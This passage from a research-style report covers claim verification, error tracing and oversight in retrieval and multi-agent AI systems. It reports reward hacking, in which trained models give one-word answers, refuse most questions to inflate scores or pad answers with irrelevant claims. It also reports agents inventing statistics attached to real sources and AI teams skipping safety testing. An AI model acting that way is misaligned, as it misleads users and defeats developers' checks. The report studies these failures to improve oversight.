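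The first method deleted each rejected claim. The second tried to replace it with text from the source, and the third tried to rewrite it. In the last two, the system checked the new text and deleted the claim if no replacement passed. The control was the same 916 answers, unchanged.

Mulakkayala and colleagues used the same Qwen model as verifier and judge, so they added two judges from other model families, Llama and Gemma. The table shows how far each repair reduced the share of answers with unsupported content compared with the control, in percentage points.

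| Repair | Qwen judge | Llama judge | Gemma judge | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 39.2 | 26.1 | 4.3 | 62.0% |
| Replace with source text | 31.7 | 22.3 | 2.8 | 71.6% |
| Rewrite | 28.4 | 20.9 | 1.5 | 79.3% |

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, but their estimates of the improvement differed greatly. Qwen's estimate was the largest, which would fit a preference for its own model family. Gemma's could not have been large, because it labelled more than 94% of the answers in every condition as containing unsupported content. None of the judges' labels matched the human labels well. Even the best judge labelled as clean only about a quarter of the flagged answers that people had marked as clean.

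On the 6,921 claims that Mulakkayala and colleagues could match to the human labels, the verifier caught 85.8% of the unsupported claims, but only 40.1% of its rejections were correct. Calculated from their counts, the share of unsupported claims was 17.4% before checking and 3.9% among the claims that passed. However, the system also edited 83.5% of the clean answers it received. The annotators may have missed some errors in those answers, but many of the edits probably removed sound claims.

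The examples show other losses. One claim was "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supported the possible prison term but not the date. Because the software hadn't split the claim, deletion removed the whole claim, while rewriting kept the part about prison. In another case, the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence from the source about its menu, which was supported but didn't describe the ambiance. The study didn't measure whether people found the repaired answers useful, so it doesn't show which method is best.

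Chaganti found a similar trade-off with a small research model. Deleting weakly supported claims, revising them and changing their citations each raised the share of supported claims by about the same amount. None of them beat plain retrieval on a measure that also counted how many of the relevant papers the answer cited, and repairing a draft can't add evidence the system never found.

### When a verifier's score becomes a training reward

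Developers can also use a verifier while training the generator. The generator writes several answers, the verifier scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If this works, the generator makes fewer errors on its own and needs no verifier when a user asks a question.

A model can raise its score without becoming more accurate. If the reward is the share of claims with support, an answer with one safe claim earns the full reward, and a vague figure like "below 10%" earns as much as a precise one like "4.1%". *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that training for this share tends to produce shorter, less detailed answers. If the reward also counts detail, a model can raise its score by adding true but irrelevant claims.

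In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five training methods. Some of the gains held up, but none of the methods reproduced in full. FLAME reached a biography FActScore of 54.2, above the 47.9 in the original paper, but the claim that it didn't reduce helpfulness failed to hold. Judges preferred its answers to those of a model with ordinary training only 37.7% of the time, against the published 51.2%. When they applied all five methods to the same model with 8 billion weights, none significantly improved on the untrained model, apart from two results on long answers.

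The models had learned different ways to satisfy their rewards. FAITH, which its developers designed for short questions, gave one-word answers to requests for long ones. A released version of KnowRL, a method that rewards admitting ignorance, declined most questions on a factual test, and its score rose because the measure left out refusals. FactGRPO's reward for an answer with $T$ claims, $S$ of them supported, is

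$$r=\frac{S}{T+1}+a\log(S+1)+b\,q$$

where $q$ is a language model's rating of relevance, and the weights $a$ and $b$ set how much detail and relevance count. Even the first term favours long answers. Five claims with four supported earn 4/6, or 0.67, while fifty claims with forty supported earn 40/51, or 0.78, at the same accuracy. In the reproduction, 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the request.

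This reproduction doesn't prove that such rewards can't work. The FactGRPO run used a tenth as much training as the original, and all five methods might do better on larger models. Some of the measures were also flawed, since removing irrelevant claims lowered accuracy by 4–15 points for every method that gave long answers.

Developers have tried several remedies. *FactAlign* (2024) uses F1@K, which combines the share of claims with support, $P=S/T$, with a measure of detail, $R_K=\min(1,S/K)$:

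$$\text{F1@}K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

With $K=100$, ten supported claims and no errors score only 0.18, which removes the advantage of very short answers but encourages long ones. A better target might be the number of facts the question requires. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a similar approach, preparing a checklist of facts for each question before training, and also rewards general quality and penalises excessive length. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) rewards both a correct final answer and support for each reasoning step, so a model can't get full marks for a chain of true statements that leads to the wrong answer.

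None of these rewards removes the verifier's own mistakes. A model trained against one verifier for long enough may learn what that verifier wrongly approves, and the same verifier can't detect the problem. Developers should evaluate the trained model with a different verifier and a sample of human judgements, and report how long its answers are and how often it declines to answer.

### Whether a verifier's approval justifies a claim

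A good verifier gives users a reason to believe the claims that pass. In the example, a claim that passes has a 2.3% chance of being false, down from 10% before checking. Sparrow and Flenady would also require someone to accept responsibility for the output. A company that had measured its verifier on similar questions and vouched for the results might meet that condition.

However, this reason is the same for all 875 passed claims, including the 20 false ones. A user who doubts Springfield's rate can't tell from the 2.3% whether it is one of the 20, so she needs the table. The average may not apply to her question either, since GauntletScore's balanced accuracy ranges from 60.0% to 90.6% across the datasets in LLM-AggreFact. In most cases, then, a verifier lowers the error rate, but the justification for a claim is still the evidence that the verifier read.

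A check can help justify a claim when it derives the claim. If a program sorts the rates of all sixty cities and Springfield's is lowest, the records and the sorting together justify the ranking, and anyone with the table can repeat the calculation. Similarly, a solver's proof can help justify the claim that a resident qualifies for the retraining grant, provided that the rule and her details are correct. By contrast, running a language-model judge again may only repeat its mistake.

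A system should store the evidence with each verdict. GauntletScore keeps every reader's answers, and the program in *Beyond fabrication* shows the file entry that supports each number it approves. The operator can also use the stored evidence to find verdicts that need rechecking. When the statistics office revises Springfield's rate in March, the system needs to recheck every claim it approved using the February table.

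## Errors that arise between components

Suppose a statistics office publishes a page headed "2025 figures cover January to June", above a table that lists Springfield's unemployment rate as 4.1%. The retriever splits the page into passages and returns the one with the table. A reader agent copies the figure correctly, the writer states that the rate was 4.1% in 2025, and the verifier confirms that the passage lists 4.1% for 2025. The rate for the full year is later reported as 4.5%. Every component worked as designed, but none was responsible for keeping the heading with the table.

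A system can also fail when the generator has the information it needs. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) describes cases in which every retrieved passage contained the right information, but the generator still answered wrongly when it received the passages together. A test of the retriever alone would have found no errors.

### Multiplying the stages

Imagine a system with four stages that must all succeed. It interprets the question correctly 95% of the time, finds the right record 91% of the time, extracts the fact correctly 98% of the time and states it correctly 97% of the time. If the stages fail independently, the chance that all four succeed is

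$$0.95\times0.91\times0.98\times0.97\approx0.82$$

Nearly one answer in five is wrong, although no stage fails more than 9% of the time. The consultancy Improving calls this compounding of errors Lusser's law, after an engineer who used it in the 1940s to explain why rockets built from reliable parts kept failing. Longer chains fail much more often. If each of twenty steps succeeds 95% of the time, all twenty succeed in only 36% of runs.

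Real stages are not independent, because an obscure city or an ambiguous question can be hard for all of them. If the failures in the example overlapped as much as possible, the system would be right 91% of the time, and if they never overlapped, 81%. So the estimate of 82% is close to the worst case, but only if developers measured each stage on the inputs it receives in use. They often test a stage by itself, on clean inputs. A reader agent that extracts 98% of facts from the correct page may do much worse with ten pages about other towns called Springfield. The exact rule for stages $A$ to $D$ is

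$$P(\text{all right})=P(A)\,P(B\mid A)\,P(C\mid A,B)\,P(D\mid A,B,C)$$

where $P(C\mid A,B)$ is how often stage $C$ succeeds when $A$ and $B$ already have. A score from an isolated test can stand in for that number only if the test inputs resemble what $A$ and $B$ really pass on.

Later stages can also correct an earlier error. A generator can sometimes supply a fact that the search missed, and a verifier can catch a misreading unless it is prone to the same errors as the generator. But later stages can also make an error worse. Mishra and colleagues point out that the generator in a fixed pipeline can't pause to get missing information, so a poor search can lead to an invented answer.

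### When a better part makes a worse system

Raising the retriever's success rate from 91% to 95% should raise the whole system's from 82% to 86% if the other components perform as before. But suppose the developers do this by returning more passages, and the extra text distracts the reader agent, whose rate falls from 98% to 93%. The system's rate then drops to 81%, slightly below where it started. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes this trade-off. Returning more passages means missing fewer relevant ones, but it adds irrelevant text and can place the useful passage in the middle of a long input, where models tend to overlook it.

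Adding a retriever can lower accuracy. *In RAG We Trust?* reports that the generator was about six points less accurate with ordinary search results than with none. It failed to answer eight questions correctly that it could answer from its weights, because the search didn't find the answers and the generator was instructed to use only the retrieved text. The questions were about well-known people and things, so the test favoured answering from the weights.

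*Fixes That Fail* (2021) shows that improving an upstream model can increase a downstream model's errors even without distracting text. In one illustration, an upstream model predicts a position for each data point, and a downstream model separates two classes of points with a straight line. A more accurate upstream model can move the points to positions where no straight line separates the classes. The downstream model then makes more mistakes, even after its developers retrain it on the more accurate positions.

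Kim and Lee (2025), in *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, report a similar paradox in a legal AI system. They put 1,039 real questions from Korean citizens to 12 combinations of retriever, reranker and generator, and compared the answers with those of government experts. The retriever selected 200 articles of law, the reranker reordered them by relevance, and the generator received the top 20. Answers tended to be better when the ranking was better, but worse when the system found more of the laws the experts had cited. Kim and Lee attribute the worse answers to information overload.

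The second finding is weak. Only four of its 36 tests were statistically significant, although all four showed worse answers. Overload is also an odd explanation, because the generator received 20 articles regardless of how many were relevant. And since the tests compared different questions within each setup, the questions with high recall may have been harder in some other way.

The study also shows how hard it is to assign errors to components after the fact. GPT-4o, one of the two generators, judged all the answers and named a cause for each error. It attributed 71–73% of its own errors to misinterpreting the law and only 26–28% to retrieval. Yet for 52–56% of the questions, the retrievers had found none of the laws that the experts cited. The judge's prompt contained the question and the two answers but apparently not the retrieved articles, so it had little basis for distinguishing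 retrieval errors from misinterpretation.

### Tracing an error back through the agents

In DataGemma, comparing the model's question with the database's reply was enough to trace most errors to the interface between them. A team of agents has many more handovers. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan et al., 2026) presents a method for finding which agent introduced each faulty sentence in a research report. The paper applies it to Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the top three open-source systems on a public leaderboard for research agents. In all three, searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles and writes the final report.

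The method's basic step is a local test, which compares a sentence that an agent wrote with the material that the agent received. It assumes that this material is correct, so an agent that faithfully repeats another agent's mistake passes. A language model, GPT-5 mini, carries out the test:

1. Find all the passages in the agent's inputs that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it even when taken together, the error is a **hallucination**.
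2. Discard the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is **uncited input reliance**.
3. Find the sentence's own citations. If it has none, the error is an **uncited output**.
4. Keep only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these don't support it, the error is **insufficient citations**.

A sentence that passes all four steps is correct. Text that a searcher copied word for word passes a simpler test if the whole page supports it. An excerpt fails if it leaves out necessary context, such as the heading above Springfield's table.

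Dropped citations are easy to find this way. In one AI-Q run, a researcher's note quoted Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders and linked to it. The orchestrator paraphrased the quotation and left out the link. In another run, a note about central banks' reserves cited one World Bank document, but the orchestrator cited a different one. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cite the identifiers of the system's internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader.

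Hirsch and colleagues ran the local test on up to ten sentences per agent for each of 20 research questions. The first five rows of the table give the percentage of sampled items with an error.

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |
| Reporter (writes the first draft) | – | 61.6 | – |
| Researcher | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Searcher's summaries | 62.0 | 0.9 | 14.9 |
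| Searcher's excerpts | 3.8 | 6.4 | – |
| Share of final-report errors traced to the orchestrator | 84.7 | 52.6 | 100.0 |

Agents that handled one page at a time made the fewest errors. AI-Q's search summaries, which cover several pages, failed 62.0% of the time, while MS-Agent's summaries of single pages failed 0.9% of the time. Different models wrote the two kinds of summary, so the number of pages may not explain the whole gap. Excerpts had low failure rates partly because copied text can fail the test in only one way.

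Hirsch and colleagues trace an error by starting with a sentence in the final report that needs a citation but lacks one that supports it. They run the local test on the orchestrator first. If the orchestrator fails, they attribute the error to it. If it passes, they repeat the test on the agents that wrote the passages that supported the sentence, and continue until they find a fault or reach an original web page.

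The method traced one error back through three agents. A searcher's summary stated that a new US Space Force office would feed tracking data into shared databases, a claim that appeared in none of the retrieved pages. The researcher repeated the claim and attached the links that came with the summary, and the orchestrator repeated it again, so a reader of the report would have seen an invented plan with links to real articles. The method attributed the error to the searcher because the other two agents had accurately reported what they were given.

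### Why the orchestrator gets most of the blame

AI-Q's researcher made errors more than twice as often as its orchestrator, yet 84.7% of the report's errors were traced to the orchestrator and only 14.8% to the researcher. This is possible because many of the researcher's sentences never reach the report, and the researcher's notes include excerpts from the pages they cite, which lets the orchestrator avoid some of the errors. The orchestrator decides the final wording and citations of every sentence in the report. About 70% of its errors were citation errors, and the rest were hallucinations.

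The pattern may depend on the models. AI-Q's orchestrator runs on GPT-5.2 and its researcher on a much smaller open model. TrajectoryKit uses one small model throughout, and 95% of the errors in its reports were hallucinations. These were often precise statistics that the orchestrator had invented and attached to real sources. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the model's ability matters more than the system's design, but they didn't test this by swapping models between roles.

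Two changes to AI-Q were tested on a larger set of 50 questions. One replaced the researcher's notes with excerpts from the cited pages. The other added an instruction to the orchestrator not to use uncited information.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 |
| Excerpts instead of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 |
| Instruction to avoid uncited information | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 |

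Neither change noticeably affected the overall quality of the reports. The gains in recall are promising but not much larger than the standard errors (the figures after ±), so chance could account for some of them. Comparing the versions question by question would be more convincing, because they all answered the same questions.

The instruction also seems to have changed which errors the orchestrator made. Uncited outputs fell from 48% to 13% of its errors, but citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%, so the other kinds must have made up a larger share. The orchestrator may sometimes have added a citation that didn't cover the whole sentence.

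### Testing the method

Hirsch and colleagues checked the local test against human judgement on 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two people labelled each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. The test's label matched the human label for 76% of the sentences. With so few sentences, the true rate could plausibly be between about 63% and 86%, and the check didn't cover the other two systems.

Mistakes in the local test don't affect all agents equally. Suppose a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator copies it accurately. If the test wrongly fails the orchestrator, the tracing stops before it reaches the researcher. If the orchestrator is faulty but passes, the tracing continues to earlier agents, where it may find nothing wrong. False alarms therefore raise the last agent's count and lower the counts for earlier agents.

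Even a perfect test would tend to attribute the failure to the orchestrator when two agents have made mistakes. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method records only the dropped citation. If a developer restores the citation, the sentence will still be wrong.

The definition of uncited input reliance has a similar effect. In one example, a researcher's note explained without a citation how a type of model can show which data it relied on. The orchestrator used the explanation, and the method counted the error against the orchestrator. Hirsch and colleagues assume that an agent should never use uncited material. That rule is reasonable, but the researcher could also have prevented the error by citing its source. The 84.7% is best read as the share of errors that the orchestrator introduced or should have stopped. Improving the researcher could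 therefore remove more than 14.8% of the errors.

### Stale copies and circular sources

Tracing a claim only as far as a web page won't reveal an error in the page itself. The page may be wrong because somebody corrected the original record but not the copies. When the statistics office revises Springfield's rate, the old figure can remain in a search index, a saved web page, an agent's notes and last spring's news stories, and a retriever may find any of these before the new one.

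Retracted scientific papers are a documented example. In September 2025, MIT Technology Review reported asking four AI research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. The tools cited between 5 and 18 of the papers without noting the retractions. A retraction notice on the publisher's site doesn't automatically reach every database and repository that holds the paper. A system should store the date and origin of each copy and check the original for corrections before relying on the copy.

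AI systems can also use AI-written text as a source. The Verge reported in March 2023 that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had said Google had shut down its chatbot, Bard. Bing cited a news article about a post in which Bard had made the false claim, apparently based on a joke in an online forum. The Space Force error happened the same way within a single system, where one model used another's summary as evidence.

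Circular sourcing can make an unsupported claim look well supported. Suppose a system writes, without evidence, that a battery plant lowered Springfield's unemployment, and three websites publish AI-written articles that repeat the claim. The next time somebody asks, the retriever finds three pages that agree, and the verifier correctly reports that all three entail the claim. An operator should count independent origins rather than pages. If all three pages would have contained a different claim had the first system given a different answer, they count as one source.

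### When two components could each have prevented the error

Components can't bear answerability, so calling one "to blame" can only mean that changing it would have prevented the error. Often this is true of more than one component. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps adjust, would have turned the failure into a success. If $C$ is the set of decisive mistakes, each written as an agent $i$ and a step $t$, they blame the earliest:

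$$(i^*,t^*)=\arg\min_{(i,t)\in C} t$$

This rule can reverse Hirsch and colleagues' verdict. In the case of the uncited note, the earliest decisive mistake was probably the researcher's, since the orchestrator might well have kept a citation if it had received one, but the first fault found by working backwards is the orchestrator's. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues for blaming the earlier step, since blaming the last visible error confuses detecting a problem with causing it. That makes sense for an engineer who wants to stop the error at its source. But many sources are web pages that the engineer can't fix, so strengthening the last component that could catch the error may help more.

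Neither rule works when no single correction would prevent the failure. In that case, *DCFA* (2026) picks the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a harder case, diffuse causation, in which many individually reasonable actions combine to cause harm and only the whole group of agents can be called the cause.

Experts often disagree about ordinary failures too. Zhang and colleagues had three experts annotate 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, and the experts were unsure about 15–30% of their own labels before they discussed them. The best automated method identified the agent the experts had agreed on 53.5% of the time, but the agreed step only 14.2% of the time. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Kim and colleagues had three experts label 289 failures independently, without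 asking them to reach agreement. Of the steps that at least one expert marked as a cause, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. Some of the disagreement was about strategy. For example, an analyst who expected the agents to start with a web search blamed a different step from one who thought it acceptable to start by writing code.

In and colleagues conclude that automated methods scored low largely because the tests accept a single right answer. When they instead scored models on how well the models ranked the steps that experts had marked, all the models did much better than chance. These rankings are useful for deciding what to inspect first, but agreement with experts doesn't establish that fixing a step would have prevented the failure. Testing that requires changing the step and running the system again.

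Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, do rerun the system, and they give each participant a degree of responsibility instead of naming one culprit:

$$\rho=\frac{1}{|X|+|W|}$$

Here $X$ is a smallest set of actions that would have to change to prevent the outcome, and $W$ is a set of other actions that the test holds fixed. If a reader agent misreads Springfield's rate and a verifier approves the misreading, correcting either mistake would have kept the error from the user, so each scores 1. If two retrieved pages contain the same wrong rate and either would have been enough to mislead the generator, both would have to change, so each scores ½. The scores are not shares of the blame and need not add up to 1.

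Du and Chen tested this on agents that solved school mathematics problems. Three solvers worked in parallel, and an aggregator had a stated duty to combine their answers correctly. They had expected joint causes to be rare, but both a solver and the aggregator were causes in 138 of 145 failures. The aggregator could have prevented nearly all of these failures by doing its duty. Most of the failures came from faults the researchers had planted, so the proportion may differ in ordinary use.

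Causing an error is also different from failing in a duty. An agent can cause an error without being at fault if it follows its instructions but passes on a wrong figure. A verifier that skips its check on a claim is at fault even if the claim happens to be true and no error results. When Du and Chen changed only the duties and kept the causal facts the same, their verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. Similarly, if AI-Q's developers made the researcher responsible for citing every sentence, the researcher would be at fault for the uncited note, even though the log of what happened would be identical.

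### Cascades

Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use "cascade" to describe how effects build up from one component to the next. They give the hypothetical example of a company's mental health chatbot. An employee mentions in passing that she feels overwhelmed. A database adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the combined text as a crisis, and a language model writes a response to a crisis. The exchange ends in a formal report. Testing the language model alone wouldn't reveal the problem, because its response suits the input it received from the earlier components. Testing the whole chatbot might reveal the unnecessary report but not which step led to it.

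Neumann and Singh therefore want auditors to examine the connections between components as well as the components themselves and the finished product. Their paper proposes a research agenda but doesn't test an auditing method. Tracing like that of Hirsch and colleagues could be part of such a method, since it records what each agent received and passed on.

Tracing an error this way requires a complete log, but in commercial systems different companies often control different components. Neumann and Singh call this the stakeholder side of a cascade, in which each company usually sees only the part it manages. Hirsch and colleagues could trace errors because the three systems were open source, but they still had to write separate software to read each system's logs. Even in AI-Q, an outside company's search service writes the summaries that had errors 62.0% of the time. A user who followed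 the links in the Space Force report could see that the articles didn't mention the plan, but without the log she couldn't tell whether the orchestrator, the researcher or the search service had invented it.

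## Assigning oversight to components and people

Checking takes time and money, so a company that runs a question-answering system has to decide where to check most closely. It could focus on the component that makes the most errors, the one whose errors reach the user, or the one where errors take the least time and money to find and fix. Or it could check only the finished answers.

### Where to put the checks

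The choice of component can depend on which rule is used. The example below uses invented figures, all per 1,000 claims. In it, the query step turns the user's question into a database query, reader agents extract facts from pages, and the writer produces the final text.

| Component | Errors | Errors that reach the user | Cost of a check | User-facing errors the check stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
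| Query step | 10 | 9 | \$2 | 8 |
| Reader agents | 60 | 6 | \$30 | 5 |
| Writer | 20 | 18 | \$400 | 12 |

A company that watches the component with the most errors would choose the reader agents, but nine in ten of their errors never reach a user because the writer leaves most extracts out. Hirsch and colleagues found the same pattern in AI-Q, where the researcher agent made the most errors but 84.7% of the errors in the final reports traced to the orchestrator. Watching the readers still has advantages, since engineers can test them separately and better extracts help every later component.

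If a company oversaw the component whose errors reach the user, it would choose the one that writes the answer. This rule puts oversight where errors cause harm, but the company has to trace errors back through the system, and the choice of component changes as engineers make repairs. After Hirsch and colleagues told AI-Q's orchestrator to avoid uncited information, the orchestrator's share of the errors fell to 77.0% and the researcher component's share rose from 14.8% to 23.0%.

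The cheapest place to check is the query step, where a program can compare the city and year in the query with those in the question. Stopping an error there costs 25 cents, compared with \$6 at the reader agents and about \$33 at the writer. Ease of checking also matters when people do the checking, because they defer more to an AI's output when it is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. But a company that looked only at cost would run only the cheap checks and would never check claims that nobody can verify cheaply, such as that a battery plant lowered unemployment.

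A better rule also counts the harm. Suppose a check costs $k$ per claim and stops a share $c$ of the false claims, and each false claim that reaches a user does harm worth $H$. If a share $e$ of the claims would otherwise reach users with an error, the check pays for itself when

$$e\,c\,H>k \qquad\text{or}\qquad e>\frac{k}{cH}$$

Checking the writer's claims costs 40 cents per claim and stops two-thirds of the errors. If a false claim does \$50 of harm, checking is worth the expense when more than 1.2% of claims are false, and the writer's rate of 1.8% is above that threshold. If the harm is only \$20, the threshold rises to 3% and checking is no longer worth it. This calculation omits the harm from wrongly rejecting true claims, which can be large for an automatic verifier.

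A reviewer needs a good estimate of the error rate. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI reviewers checked drafts, 30% of which contained a planted error. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, 29 of 40 reviews didn't look anything up, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of cases. When the prompt gave the true rate, every review included a lookup and no wrong figure got through. The false estimate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but missed errors lost an average of 135 minutes per draft, since the test counted each one as a loss of 600 minutes.

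Checking only the finished answer tests what the user reads, so it can catch an error whichever component or combination of components caused it. An outside auditor who can't see the components can also do it. However, as in Neumann and Singh's chatbot example, the check may reveal a failure without showing which component to repair. The checker may also have to find evidence that an earlier component already had.

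The best place for a check depends on the claim. Springfield's rate is best checked at the query step, because most of DataGemma's wrong figures came from the step between the model's question and the database, and a mismatched city or year is easy to detect there. Checking the writer's sentence about the ranking would mean comparing the cities again. It takes less work to have software count the cities before the comparison and stop if there are fewer than sixty.

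The writer probably makes most of the errors about the cause and passes them to the user, and no earlier step offers a simple test. A program can flag words like "because" in the finished answer, and a person can then look for a study that estimates the plant's effect. A company should therefore run simple automatic checks at every step, sample its finished answers, and reserve most of its reviewers' time for claims that could do serious harm.

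### An owner for every component

Each component also needs somebody who will fix it. The table gives one way to divide the work.

| Component | What to log | What to test | Who owns the fix | When to stop or decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router and query step | The query, the chosen source and any skipped lookup | Questions with a known correct query | Search engineer | The question fits several places or measures: ask the user |
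| List of approved sources | Each decision, its reason and who made it | A sample of sources, for errors and conflicts of interest | Source editor | No approved source covers the claim |
| Records | Each value's date, version and history of changes | A sample of values against the originals, and missing entries | Records owner | The copy is past its refresh date |
| Retriever | Passages with their headings and dates | Questions with and without an answer in the store | Search engineer | Nothing relevant comes back after a second query |
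| Reader agents | What each agent received and extracted | Extracts against the full page | Agent engineer | The extract lacks a place, date or unit |
| Writer | The evidence for each sentence | Answers after someone removes or alters the evidence | Model engineer | A claim has no evidence: leave it out or mark it as unverified |
| Verifier | Each verdict with its evidence | Known true and false claims of each kind | An engineer outside the writer's team | The evidence is incomplete, or nobody has measured the verifier on such claims |
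| Whole answer | The final text and users' complaints | A random sample, plus serious claims | Answer owner | A serious fault recurs: suspend that kind of answer |

The records owner corrects wrong values when people report them and decides how often to refresh the copies. The statistics office owns its original table, but somebody at the company has to own the copy that the system reads. That person needs the authority to change a value or withdraw it, or a reported error may wait in a queue while the system repeats it.

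The source editor decides which sources count as authoritative for each kind of claim. For Springfield's rate, she might put the statistics office above a newspaper, and for the plant's effect, an independent study above one that the battery company paid for. A mistake here is hard to detect later, because a verifier will approve any claim that an approved source supports. The editor should publish the list with her reasons and let people challenge it. A news organisation may already employ people with these skills. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that offering AI answers extends a publisher's editorial responsibility to choosing, summarising and crediting sources.

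Sometimes two good sources disagree because they measure different things. One office may count only people who are looking for work as unemployed, while another includes those who have given up looking. In this case, the editor should set a default and require the answer to name the definition it uses, rather than permanently choose one source over the other.

### Carrying a source through every step

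A provenance record stays attached to a claim and lists where its content came from and what each component did to it. In the previous example of a lost heading, the record for Springfield's rate could look like this:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Query | City of Springfield, unemployment rate, 2025 |
| Database | Value 4.1; February version; note: "covers January to June" |
| Reader agent | Copied the value and the note |
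| Writer | Wrote "was 4.1% in 2025"; used the value but not the note |
| Verifier | Compared the sentence with the value and the note; rejected it |

The rejection is possible because the note stayed attached to the number. After a revision, the company can also use the record to find every claim that used the old version.

Ordinary software should attach the identifiers, because models sometimes drop or swap citations when they rewrite text. Components should add entries without deleting earlier ones. A claim that combines several records should list all of them, so the record for the ranking would contain sixty rates and the sorting step. If an outside search service returns a summary without its source pages, the record should mark the origin as unknown. Otherwise, a later component might find a page that seems to match and present it as the origin.

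Saving the pages themselves is also useful. Hirsch and colleagues used the systems' logs to list every address the agents had retrieved, and discarded any cited address that wasn't on the list. They also read the pages from the logs instead of downloading them again, which avoided problems with paywalls and pages that had changed.

A provenance record shows what the writer received, but not whether the answer relied on it. Publishing complete records is also risky. Neumann and Singh warn that more transparency can help attackers, and suggest disclosing details selectively. Most users probably need only the source, its date and the query. The company can keep the full record for engineers and auditors.

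### How many claims to check

Logs can't show whether claims are true, so somebody has to check a sample. If a fault affects a share $p$ of claims, the chance that a random sample of $n$ claims contains at least one instance is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance, the sample needs

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a fault that affects 1% of claims, the formula gives 299, or about 300. If the reviewers check 300 claims and find no instance, the company can be reasonably confident that the fault affects less than 1% of claims, but it can't conclude that the fault never happens. The formula assumes that the claims are independent. Three hundred claims from ten long reports may share the same few mistakes, so it is better to take one claim from each of 300 answers.

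A random sample of 300 claims will probably miss errors in rare, serious claims. Suppose one claim in 200 is about whether someone qualifies for Springfield's retraining grant, and 10% of these claims are wrong. Such errors then make up only 0.05% of all claims. The sample has a 14% chance of containing one of these errors and a 22% chance of containing no claims about the grant. For a 95% chance of seeing an error, the company would have to check about 6,000 claims.

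If the reviewers sample only from claims about the grant, they need to check just 29. The company should therefore draw a separate sample for each kind of claim that could cause someone to lose money, health or liberty. If it also wants an overall error rate, it has to weight each sample by how common that kind of claim is, or the serious claims will count too much.

Reviewers should also sample claims that the verifier has passed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in the main US food assistance programme, using an AI checker that could not detect some kinds of error. Even when the AI flagged every error it could detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target. Adding ordinary reviews, which can find errors in unflagged cases, raised the number to 27.

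### When a team shares the duty

The whole answer may need an owner even if every component already has one, because each member of a team can do its own part and assume that somebody else is checking the result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens with AI agents.

In one task, either a single agent or a team of nine wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below \$1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose how much to prioritize safety over cost. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, and all nine agents ran on the same Claude model.

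The teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, 36 for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for the other two. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the others. A company therefore can't assume that a model that is careful alone will stay careful in a team.

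Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis task. With Mythos Preview, the teams were less likely than the single agent to test the complete program, to discover harm, and to try to fix the harm they discovered. The next table shows how much each arrangement raised the share of cases caught, averaged over the five models, and how much of the gain remained after adjusting statistically for these three behaviours.

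| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team, in points | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was one of the coders, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. Most of the lead's benefit disappears after the adjustment, which suggests the benefit came from more testing and fixing. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, hardly changed testing and fixing, but it seems to have made the coders more cautious in their own parts. Combining the lead and the document was the most reliable arrangement, while each alone worked unevenly across models and tasks.

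Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. In the sepsis task, telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety, or requiring them to report concerns to the manager, also wasn't enough.

Shared duty is a plausible explanation, but it is not proven. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, so it may have been more likely to find carelessness in runs that ended badly, although it had to quote evidence. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their main tasks involved building software, not checking facts.

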